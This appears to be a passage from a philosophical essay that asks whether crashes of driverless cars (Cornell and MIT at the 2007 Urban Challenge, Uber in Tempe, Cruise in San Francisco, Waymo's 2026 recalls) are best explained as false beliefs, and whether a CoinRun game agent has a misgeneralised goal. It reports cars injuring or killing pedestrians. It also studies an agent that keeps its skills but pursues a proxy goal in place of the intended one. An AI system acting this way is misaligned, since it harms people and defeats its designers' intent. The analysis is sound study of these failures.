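Stanley's phantom obstacles caused a few swerves in the desert, where there was little to hit. Later driverless cars shared the road with other cars and people. After three of their crashes, investigators published enough of the cars' records to reconstruct, almost second by second, what the software had registered and how the car responded.

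### Two robots at a junction

In November 2007, eleven driverless cars drove around a disused air base in California in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a successor to the race that Stanley won. Four and a half hours in, Cornell University's car, Skynet, was turning at a junction when it braked, backed up almost to the stop line and set off again. MIT's car, Talos, came up from behind, pulled out to pass on the left and then cut in front. Skynet drove forward and the two collided at about walking pace. Both finished the race. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), written by members of both teams, uses the logs to work out what each car's software had registered.

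Spectators thought Skynet was behaving erratically when it backed up in a clear junction. Its software, which grouped sensor readings into objects and tracked them over time, had assigned some readings to the wrong object and so registered an obstacle in the lane that did not exist. Braking hard and then backing up to try the turn from a better position would have made sense if the obstacle had been real. Ascribing to Skynet the false belief that the lane was blocked therefore explains the manoeuvre, just as a false belief explained Stanley's swerve on the lake bed.

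It is less clear what had the belief. Skynet's obstacle map deleted the phantom after about two seconds. But the planner's operational layer, which worked out a drivable path, had already adjusted its constraints to allow for the phantom, and it went on to declare the lane blocked. Someone who read only the map would have concluded that Skynet no longer believed the obstacle was there, and expected it to drive on.

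The same layer caused the next delay. Skynet modelled the lane as straight lines between GPS points, which cut off part of this sharp turn, and concrete barriers filled much of the remaining space. Tiny errors in the laser readings could therefore make the turn look impossible. Fletcher and colleagues write that, as Talos went past, the operational layer "continued to believe the forward path infeasible". When the readings shifted slightly, Skynet found a path and drove forward, with Talos alongside.

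In this last move, Skynet was closer to being ignorant of Talos than to being wrong about it, and no false belief about Talos explains what it did. One layer of the planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane as Skynet modelled it, and another because Talos was not yet in the way. The lasers on Skynet's sides gave only a rough position and no speed, and Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the collision.

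Talos did misrepresent Skynet. Its software sorted obstacles into moving and static ones, and had no category for vehicles. An early version had counted anything about the size of a car as a car, which produced many false alarms in cluttered streets. Sorting by motion worked better, but as Talos drove along, different parts of a wall came into view, which made the wall seem to move. The team therefore counted an object as moving only if its speed exceeded 3 metres per second. Skynet was moving at 1.5 metres per second, so Talos classed it as static. Talos planned a path close beside it, as it would with a concrete barrier, and then turned right to line up with the lane ahead.

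Fletcher and colleagues conclude that Talos would have got past Skynet if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than 3 metres per second, because Talos's software would then have marked the ground in front of Skynet as off limits. Other incidents that day support both conclusions. When a quicker robot called Odin approached, Talos braked and turned hard to avoid it. When a robot called Caroline crept towards Talos, Talos kept adjusting its path to squeeze past what it had registered as a static obstacle, and the two collided. So the claim that Talos took slow cars for fixed objects also explains the collision with Caroline, which it was not devised to explain.

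Talos's planner made no forecast for anything labelled a "static obstacle" and steered through the gaps beside it, which is safe only if the obstacle stays where it is. On an account like Millikan's, in which a state's content depends on what uses it, the label was false of Skynet, which was about to pull forward. The planner's use of the label also counts against the reply that "static obstacle" only meant "slower than 3 metres per second", which was true of Skynet.

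An interpreter who didn't know about the threshold would have made the wrong prediction. A moment earlier, Talos had stopped because Skynet had backed onto the spot Talos was heading for, so by Dennett's working rule Talos ought to have believed that Skynet might move again. People in the race were cautious in this way, and one driver mounted the kerb rather than pass in front of Skynet while it stood still.

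From the design stance, we can explain everything these beliefs explain, and more. If a bug had not made the lane 3 metres too wide, Talos would have queued behind the vehicle following Skynet. About half a second before the collision, Talos's planner could no longer find a safe path. Its emergency routine called for maximum braking but kept the steering from the last workable path, so Talos went on turning towards Skynet. An engineer who knew the routine would predict this, but nobody would expect it of an agent that had just realised it was about to hit a car.

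### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, when the car hit her at 39 mph. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone, and Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

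The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The log shows how the system labelled her from then on, and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and along the left lane |
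| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its label. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions.

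Suppose a car's sensors detect a pedestrian 6 metres to the left of its lane and, a second later, 4.6 metres away. She is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in a little over three seconds. But if the software changes her label between the two readings, it has only one position, so it can't calculate her speed or tell that she is approaching. In Tempe, the software changed the label so often that it kept having to start this calculation again.

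The predicted paths were a worse error than the labels, because the planner relied on them. "Other" meant that the system did not know what the object was, and "bicycle" was partly right, since Herzberg was pushing one. But until 1.5 seconds before the impact, every predicted path had her staying out of the car's way. If she had been a cyclist riding along the next lane, driving past her at 44 mph would have been normal.

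A false belief also explains what the car planned next. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system registered an unknown, stationary object partly in its lane and planned to pass it on the right. The plan could have worked if the object had been stationary. But Herzberg was walking from left to right, into the gap the car planned to use, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

We could more simply ascribe one steady belief to the car for the first four seconds, that nothing was about to enter its lane. This fits both what the car did and what the planner was working from. But it is hard to see how a rational agent could have come to hold that belief, which lacks the special history that Dennett thought a false belief needs. Uber's car repeatedly detected something getting closer to its lane, but discarded that evidence each time the label changed. A driver who kept changing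 her mind about what was ahead would slow down until she was sure. An interpreter who assumed the car was rational would have expected it to slow down too, but it kept going at about 44 mph.

About a second and a half before the impact, the car began to slow for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan made two seconds earlier. A witness might have thought it was slowing because it had noticed Herzberg.

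The system registered 1.2 seconds before impact that it was about to hit something, but it did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. We could describe this wait as the car doubting what it saw, but doubt doesn't explain what happened next. After that second, the system still predicted a collision, but it only sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to use the maximum braking allowed just to make a crash less severe. To explain this from the intentional stance, we would have to say that the car wanted to avoid hitting people but didn't care how hard it hit them, and it is simpler to cite Uber's braking rule.

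The design stance therefore explains the Tempe crash better than the intentional stance does, and it also shows what to repair. Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changed, and allowed it to brake hard to make a crash less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The company had made many changes by then, so we cannot tell from this how much losing the positions mattered on its own.

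### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

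Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. The car's collision detection system chose its response to a collision partly according to which side of the car had been hit. After a serious frontal collision with a person, it was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side collision, which it treated as less severe, it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It located the impact using what the car had been tracking just before. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with lasers, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane, so the system took her to be beside the car.

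The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was even after a side collision. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. We can therefore explain the pull-over by the goal of getting out of traffic and two false beliefs, that the impact was on the side and that the car had not yet reached the edge of the road. If both beliefs had been true, driving forward would have cleared the lane without running over anyone. If the system had identified the collision as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop.

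The belief about the side collision also has the kind of history that the beliefs in Tempe lacked. The car had detected an impact, and its lidar could pick up only the part of the woman that was towards the side. The conclusion was wrong, but it was not senseless given only that evidence.

Even so, the two beliefs make the pull-over understandable but not sensible. The collision system treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so it responded as though it might have hit someone. A driver who thought she had hit a person with the side of her car would get out and look. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would not have continued without investigating. To predict that the car would drive on, an interpreter needs to know from its design that Cruise's rules ranked clearing the lane above checking what the car had hit.

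Other parts of the system had registered evidence against a side collision. A quarter of a second before the impact, the car had begun to brake and steer right because it detected occupied space directly ahead. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The system briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but never classified or tracked them.

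Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the published timelines and argued that the car acted as if it were "forgetting" a pedestrian it had tracked until she was hit a few feet away. He thought her disappearance should have been enough to make the car wait for a human to check before it moved. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

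The car had also failed earlier to combine what it had predicted. Almost five seconds before it hit the woman, it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding. It checked whether either path would cross its own, but not whether they would cross each other. An ideally rational agent would have put the two predictions together. Stich thought the intentional stance could not describe this kind of lapse.

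When the dragging ended, an onlooker could easily have ascribed the wrong belief to the car, saying that it stopped because it finally realised someone was underneath. According to Cruise's published analysis, it stopped because one rear wheel had been turning differently from the others, which put the system into a fault mode. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. If all the wheels had been turning normally, a car that had realised someone was underneath should still have stopped, but on the design explanation this car would have kept going.

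From the design stance, the whole episode follows from a rule that matched responses to types of collision, together with a wrong input and a wrong map. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect in roughly these terms and says that the car would have stayed where it was with updated software. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, and the Tempe car had reported no failures. By Toribio's distinction, both cars misrepresented what was there without malfunctioning, so another car with the same software would probably have made the same mistake.

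### The car or one of its parts

Investigators attribute these errors sometimes to a component and sometimes to a whole system. Fletcher and colleagues ascribe a belief to Skynet's operational layer, but say that Talos, the whole car, perceived Skynet as static. Exponent attributes the side-collision finding to the collision detection system in one sentence and to the entire automated driving system in another.

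It seems reasonable to say that a car believes something when the relevant state controls how the whole car responds and no other part could have overruled that state at the time. By this standard, the San Francisco car took the collision to be a side impact, because that finding determined how it moved next, even though other parts of the car had better information. Skynet took its lane to be blocked when it reversed, because the planner was controlling the car and the map's correction had not yet changed the planner's output.

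The standard gives a less definite answer when different parts control different stretches of behaviour. The San Francisco car braked because it registered something in front of it, then drove forward because it registered something beside it. These states are compatible, since a person can be in front of a car at one moment and beside it the next. But a driver who brakes for something ahead and then feels a bump will assume that she has hit it. The car made no such connection, so there may be no fact about where the car as a whole took the woman to be over those two seconds, only facts about what each part registered and which part was in control.

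Ascribing beliefs only to a car's parts preserves the assumption of rationality by redescribing the error. Each part then looks fairly sensible given its inputs. The collision detector relied on the tracking data it received, and the planner in Tempe relied on the predicted paths. But however foolishly a machine behaves, we can divide it into enough parts that none of them looks foolish. Adding "or a slug" to what a coin detector's state means removes the error in the same way. The list of parts also grows until it is a description of the design, and the intentional stance no longer saves any work.

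Some parts have a better claim to beliefs than others. Skynet's operational layer searched for a path that avoided obstacles, stayed in the lane and was within the car's turning limits. If we know that it takes the lane to be blocked on the left, we can predict, without following the calculation, that it will look for a way through on the right, or stop if there is none. The collision detector had a wider range of inputs than a thermostat, but it used its finding only to choose from a short list of responses, so saying that it believed the impact was on the side adds little to that list.

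Tempe is harder because the conflicting classifications came from a single process at different times, so dividing the car into parts doesn't help. Attributing a series of short-lived beliefs to the car, some lasting a tenth of a second, is of little use for prediction, because the software may drop a belief before the car has travelled 2 metres. From the labels alone, an interpreter could not have said at 2.7 seconds before impact what the car would take Herzberg to be at 2.6. Only an interpreter who knew how the software handled a change of label could have predicted that the car would again lose track of where Herzberg had been, whatever the new label was.

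## A robotaxi that detected flood water and drove on

In each of those three crashes, the car's software had registered something false about its surroundings. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, seems to have registered roughly what was in front of it and driven into it anyway. Heavy rain had flooded part of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car slowed down but kept going, and the flood washed it into Salado Creek. It was empty and no one was hurt, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported.

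Waymo decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. It told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads, and left the space for the cause blank. The report also has no second-by-second log like the one investigators published for Tempe.

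As an interim remedy, starting on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving when and where fast roads were likely to flood. It also stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio, according to the San Antonio Report. In a letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy. The interim remedy does not indicate whether the fault lay in how the car detected water or in what it did next.

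### What the car detected

The sentence about detecting "potentially untraversable flood water" can be read in two ways. If a walker notices a poisonous mushroom and thinks it is edible, we can truly say that she noticed a poisonous mushroom, but "poisonous" is our description and not part of what she believed. Similarly, the car may have registered only that there was water ahead, and Waymo's staff may have added later that a car might not get through it. Or the car itself may have registered that it might not get through.

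The second meaning seems more likely. By the time Waymo filed the report, its staff knew that the car could not get through, and the report's previous sentence calls the section of road "untraversable" without qualification. The word "potentially" probably describes what the software had registered at the time, though a lawyer may have added it out of caution.

If that is right, the state Waymo described was not a misrepresentation, because the water was potentially untraversable and in fact untraversable. The mistake must then have come later, as when a frog's eye correctly signals a dark moving patch and another part of the frog treats it as food.

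### Three explanations of the same drive

We could explain what the car did in at least three ways:

- It took the road to be passable.
- It took the road to be possibly impassable, but gave too little weight to the danger.
- It had no belief about whether it could get through. Its software had a rule for slowing down at water on fast roads, and no condition for stopping.

We have the same difficulty with people, although we can usually ask them what they were thinking. A driver who ends up in a flooded underpass may have thought the water was shallow, or she may have known it could be deep but been in a hurry.

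Some invented numbers show why the car's behaviour does not settle the matter. Let *p* be the probability that the road is impassable, according to the car. Let *L* be the loss it would count if it drove into an impassable stretch, and *C* the cost of stopping, which on a fast road includes the risk that somebody will hit it from behind. Driving on is rational when the expected loss is less than the cost of stopping:

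*p* × *L* < *C*

Suppose that stopping carries a loss of 50. An optimistic car puts the probability that the road is impassable at only 0.02 and the loss from driving on an impassable road at 1,000, so its expected loss from driving on is 20. A reckless car puts the probability at 0.4 but the loss at only 100, so its expected loss is 40. Both cars drive on because their expected losses are below 50.

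Someone watching either car learns only that *p* × *L* is less than *C*. She can suppose that the car gave the danger any probability, however high, if she also supposes that it gave the loss little enough weight. Researchers who study how to infer goals from behaviour have proved more general results of this kind.

Dennett's procedure favours the optimistic interpretation by default. It assigns a robot the goals its makers built it to achieve, and Waymo certainly meant its cars to stay out of creeks. An interpreter who holds that goal fixed has to explain the drive by the car's beliefs, and will conclude that the car took the road to be passable. That conclusion is wrong if Waymo's sentence has its likelier meaning. Dennett did allow an interpreter to revise how much weight a system gives to each of its goals, but he gave no rule for when to revise the weights rather than the beliefs.

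The optimistic car has not clearly made a mistake about the road either. One flood doesn't refute its estimate of 0.02, since one in fifty stretches of road scored at 0.02 should turn out to be impassable. To show that the estimate was wrong, we would have to collect many such stretches and find that far more than one in fifty were impassable.

### Evidence that would separate them

The car slowed down, but it may still have taken the road to be passable with care. Drivers often slow for shallow water because it is slippery, so slowing doesn't have to mean that the car doubted it could get through.

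The slowing doesn't separate optimism from recklessness either. Suppose slowing down costs 5 and reduces the loss by a fifth. This saves the reckless car 8, so it slows down, but it would save the optimistic car only 4, so that car doesn't. If the optimistic car counts the loss as 1,500 instead of 1,000, however, its expected loss is 30 and slowing down saves 6, so it slows down and drives on, just as the reckless car does. Again, we learn only about the product of the probability and the loss.

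Slowing down can also give a car time to look again, as it did for Stanley when its camera map showed no clear way ahead. If the Waymo car slowed for that reason, it may have registered possibly impassable water from a distance and then judged it shallow on a closer look. The drive would then be a case of false belief after all. A log that showed the car's estimate falling as it approached would support this, but Waymo reported only one detection and did not say when it happened.

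The cars' behavior on slower roads is also evidence. Waymo called the problem "specific to higher-speed roadways" in a statement that Traffic Technology Today published. When streets in San Francisco flooded on 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars stopped at the water. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one halted in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that a passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times at flooded streets. This was seven months after the San Antonio incident, and Waymo may have changed the software in between.

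Cars that stop for water on city streets can evidently detect it and respond in some way other than slowing down. But we still can't tell what probability they assign to the road being impassable. The table shows what the two imaginary cars would do if the penalty for stopping were smaller, and what they would do with a passenger on board, which I assume adds 900 to the loss.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Expected loss, optimistic car | Expected loss, reckless car | Result |
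|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road, empty car | 50 | 20 | 40 | Both drive on |
| City street, empty car | 10 | 20 | 40 | Both stop |
| Fast road, passenger on board | 50 | 38 | 400 | Only the reckless car stops |

On the city street, the optimistic car stops even though it estimates a 98% chance of getting through. So a bystander on Oak Street who said the Waymo took the lane to be impassable might have been as wrong as one in San Antonio who said the Waymo there took the road to be passable.

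Adding a passenger lets us tell the two cars apart because it increases the loss by a known amount, which has a much larger effect on a car that thinks the loss is likely. We can use bets in much the same way to find out how probable a person thinks something is. The test works only if we already know how much weight the car gives a passenger, so we have to learn something about its goals before we can work out its beliefs. We would have to guess that weight for a person, but a car's designers may have written it down, if its software takes account of passengers at all.

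Belief alone could also explain the difference between fast and slow roads. A car going at 40 mph has less time to examine the water, so it may underestimate its depth. To test this, engineers could show the software the same water, equally clearly and for equally long, and change only the speed of the surrounding traffic. If the car's estimate stayed the same but its decision changed, the difference would come from how it weighed the risks or from a rule about fast roads.

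Engineers could test for a rule without a stop condition by simulating deeper water. The optimistic car should stop once its estimated probability that the water is impassable exceeds 0.05, and the reckless car once that probability exceeds 0.5. A car with only a rule for slowing down will keep driving even when the water is as deep as the car is tall.

That third explanation is closer to the second than it looks, because a programmer who decides that cars should slow but not stop on fast roads may have weighed the risk of a flood against that of a rear-end collision. But she weighed them once, in advance, and the car applies her decision whatever the water is like. It makes sense to ascribe a trade-off to the car itself only if its behaviour would change with the risks.

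The most direct evidence would be an estimate in the log. If the car recorded a probability of 0.4 that the road was impassable, then it was not the optimistic car. But naming a variable "probability" doesn't make it one. Roads that the software scores at 0.4 should turn out to be impassable about four times in ten, and the planner should become less likely to continue as the number rises. If the planner responds only to a label such as "water", then some part of the software estimated the danger, but the estimate did not guide the car. If the log contains only the label, there is little reason to ascribe to the car any belief about whether it could get through.

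The final remedy will be only limited evidence of where the fault lay. If Waymo improves how its cars judge the depth of water, that suggests their estimates were at fault, and if it adds a condition for stopping, that suggests the fault was in the response. But engineers can compensate for a fault in one place by changing another. They could make the reckless car stop by raising the loss from 100 to 200, which brings its expected loss to 80. They could also keep the loss at 100 and adjust the software to give a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The expected loss would then be 60 and the car would stop, but if 0.4 was accurate, its estimate would now be worse.

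On the public evidence, the claim that the car simply took the road to be passable is the weakest of the three, because it fits badly with Waymo's description. I don't think anyone outside the company can yet choose between the other two.

### Closed lanes and construction zones

Waymo disclosed more about another fault. In June 2026 it decided to recall 3,871 robotaxis that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did this because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Waymo thus named both a weighting fault and a recognition fault, but did not say what each had caused.

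The incidents may well have had different causes. In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past signs announcing that a ramp was closed, and Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo gave both causes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). His description would fit a car that had several hazards to avoid at once or one whose software could not work out where the lanes went.

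We can tell the two faults apart by removing the other hazards. Suppose a lorry is drifting into a robotaxi's lane and the only free space is behind a row of cones. A car that recognises the closure but gives more weight to avoiding the lorry will drive between the cones. It will stay out if the freeway is empty, whereas a car that doesn't recognise the closure may still drive in.

Waymo's remedy treated the two faults separately. In the first version of the report, filed in June, the company promised software that would avoid entering construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. The amended version, from July, added a change to the car's priorities. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo's engineers therefore seem able to adjust what the car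 takes to be there and how much that matters independently. This supports ascribing beliefs and goals to the car better than the flood report does, because there we had to supply the distinction between the two ourselves.

These changes did not prevent eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. There were no collisions or injuries, and the company was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Because Waymo had changed recognition and priorities together in June, we cannot tell from the new incidents which of the two was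 still at fault.

The company issued another recall at the same time, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic. That recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. The car had evidently detected the officer and given the directions enough weight to follow them, but it seems to have lacked a state that lasted while the officer was out of view, such as "I am still supposed to wait".

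### Calling it a failure to see

Some accounts reduce these recalls to a problem of recognition. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, stated that the cars "failed to recognize and avoid" construction zones, but left out the cars' priorities. More careful accounts include IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), which explained that in San Antonio the software had recognised the risk and slowed the car, but still let it drive into the water.

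Someone who thinks the San Antonio car failed to see the water will expect better sensors to solve the problem. Better sensors would not help a car that has no rule for stopping. They would help the reckless car only if they raised its estimate above 0.5, and a more accurate estimate might just as well be lower. The same person will also expect cars like the San Antonio one to drive into floods on city streets, but the cars in San Francisco stopped there.

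The careless description also obscures what people at Waymo decided. If a car fails to detect water, the fault may lie in a sensor or in a model trained on too few examples of floods. If it detects the water and drives on because the system gives more weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic, somebody set those priorities or approved a system that learned them. That person may have had good reasons and never thought about floods, but a regulator can ask what the reasons were.

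## A game agent that runs past the coin

Waymo's engineers seem to have adjusted their cars' priorities directly. That is harder with a system that learned its goals through reinforcement learning. In this method, programmers specify a reward, and a neural network learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it. The programmers know what they rewarded, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with the reward during training.

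### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have not played before. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the character gets the coin, hits an obstacle or has taken 1,000 steps.

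In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 of these levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that simply got stuck or died when the coin moved would have shown a capability failure instead. Their experiments were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, and they used networks that are tiny by today's standards.

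In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%, so most of the coins the agent collected must have been in its path.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed far fewer coins when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

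If levels with the coin elsewhere are rarer, ordinary training may not be enough, because it aims at a high average reward. If they make up one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the right-hand end loses at most a thousandth of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that tries to minimise the agent's worst regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result. The agent's regret on a level with the coin elsewhere could be the entire reward, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist after training that approximately maximises the average reward, but not after training that approximately minimises the worst regret. In grid-world tests, methods based on regret resisted it better, though they did not always find the behaviour required by the theory. No method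 of this kind can help if the programmers never generate levels with the coin elsewhere.

### A false belief or a different goal

At least three explanations fit an agent that runs past a coin:

- It wants the coin and takes it to be at the right-hand end.
- It wants the coin but does not recognise it away from the wall.
- It wants to go right, and the coin does not matter to it.

Only the first of these is a misrepresentation of where the coin is. Dennett's procedure would also start with it, because the agent's makers meant the agent to get the coin. The false belief would have the kind of history Dennett asked for, since the coin was at the end of every level the agent trained on.

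However, Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the agent has reached the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin visible on the screen behind it. If the agent had wanted the coin and expected to find it at the wall, it should have turned back. We could add that no evidence would change its belief that the coin is at the wall, but then the belief explains only the behaviour we invented it to explain.

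Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In training, the coin had always been just to the left of this wall, so an agent looking for the coin there should have stopped. The trained agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. This fits the goal of going right. It also fits wanting the coin and believing that it is always further to the right, but the agent would have to keep that belief even after running past the coin in plain view.

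A failure to recognise the coin is harder to rule out. Langosco and colleagues suggest at one point that such an agent might not recognise the coin in a new position, though elsewhere they describe it as having learned to move right. One could test between these explanations by leaving the coin beside the wall but putting it on a ledge, so that the agent has to jump to reach it. An agent that recognises the coin only in familiar surroundings should jump, whereas one that only wants to go right has no reason to.

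The coin may also have slightly affected the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. Armstrong and colleagues' agent beat the program that moved right by 3.63 percentage points, which they thought was plausibly due to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. The invisible coin is the better comparison because such skill gives the agent no advantage in it.

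There was a clear misrepresentation elsewhere in the system. One output of the network, called the actor, chose the moves, and another, called the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. The training program used the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's moves. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Training had corrected the critic against the rewards that actually arrived, so we have good reason to read its output as a prediction of reward, and that prediction was false at the end of a level with no coin there.

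But the critic did not control the agent. Its estimate was highest just before the passable wall, and the actor ran through the wall anyway. For the cars, it seemed reasonable to count a state as the whole system's belief if it controls what the system does. By that standard, the critic's error was not the agent's.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that the agent never had the coin as its goal. Armstrong and colleagues also treated the problem as one of goals when they developed their remedy, ACE. The method compared images from the new levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for it in the level where the original agent had kept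 jumping against the wall.

### Measuring whether there is a goal at all

"It wants to go right" may still be a grand way of describing a reflex, such as pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that compares these two kinds of explanation. An agent, in their sense, is a system that we describe by its goal, and a device is one that we describe by a rule linking inputs to outputs. If we start out undecided, the probability that a system is an agent, given its moves, is

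*P*(agent | moves) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*ᵈ)

Here *M*ₐ is the probability of those moves averaged over all the goals we are considering, and *M*ᵈ is their probability averaged over all the rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. Treated as an agent, the triangle has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it. Treated as a device, it responds only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. The device's rule has to be inferred from the moves. When a combination of last move and view first comes up, each of the four possible moves has a probability of 1/4. The move the triangle makes then has a probability of 2/5 the next time that combination comes up, and 1/2 the time after that if the triangle repeats it. A device that keeps repeating itself therefore quickly becomes easy to predict.

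The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

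The scores for the triangle that went straight to a balloon differ by 6.85, so the probability that it is an agent is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁶·⁸⁵), or about 99.9%.

These scores depend on which goals the researchers allow. The list of four goals did not include avoiding walls, though someone might say that is what the triangle in the fourth row wants. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then went to a different one. It scored 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal, worse than its 64.5 as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, its score as an agent improved to 30.3.

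Real learning systems can look as though they have a goal when they are following a rule. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to cross a grid containing lava. Its policy was a decision tree, which people can read. The tree showed that the agent had essentially learned only to keep an empty space on its left and not to step into lava, so in practice it followed the wall. Neural networks behaved the same way on this task, but people could not have found the rule by reading the networks.

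Langosco and colleagues built the comparison into their definition of goal misgeneralisation. A system misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and its moves are more probable for an agent than for a device. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never specified how low the reward must be. Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on scripted paths through a grid. A path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent's. The probability was 7% when the script imitated a system that had memorised a single route and wandered at random if it started anywhere else. They noted that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

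This method can distinguish a goal from a reflex, but not from a false belief. The grid calculation assumed that an agent goes to whichever square it wants, so a path to the old location counted as evidence that the agent wanted to be there. An agent that wanted the real goal but falsely believed the goal had not moved would take the same path.

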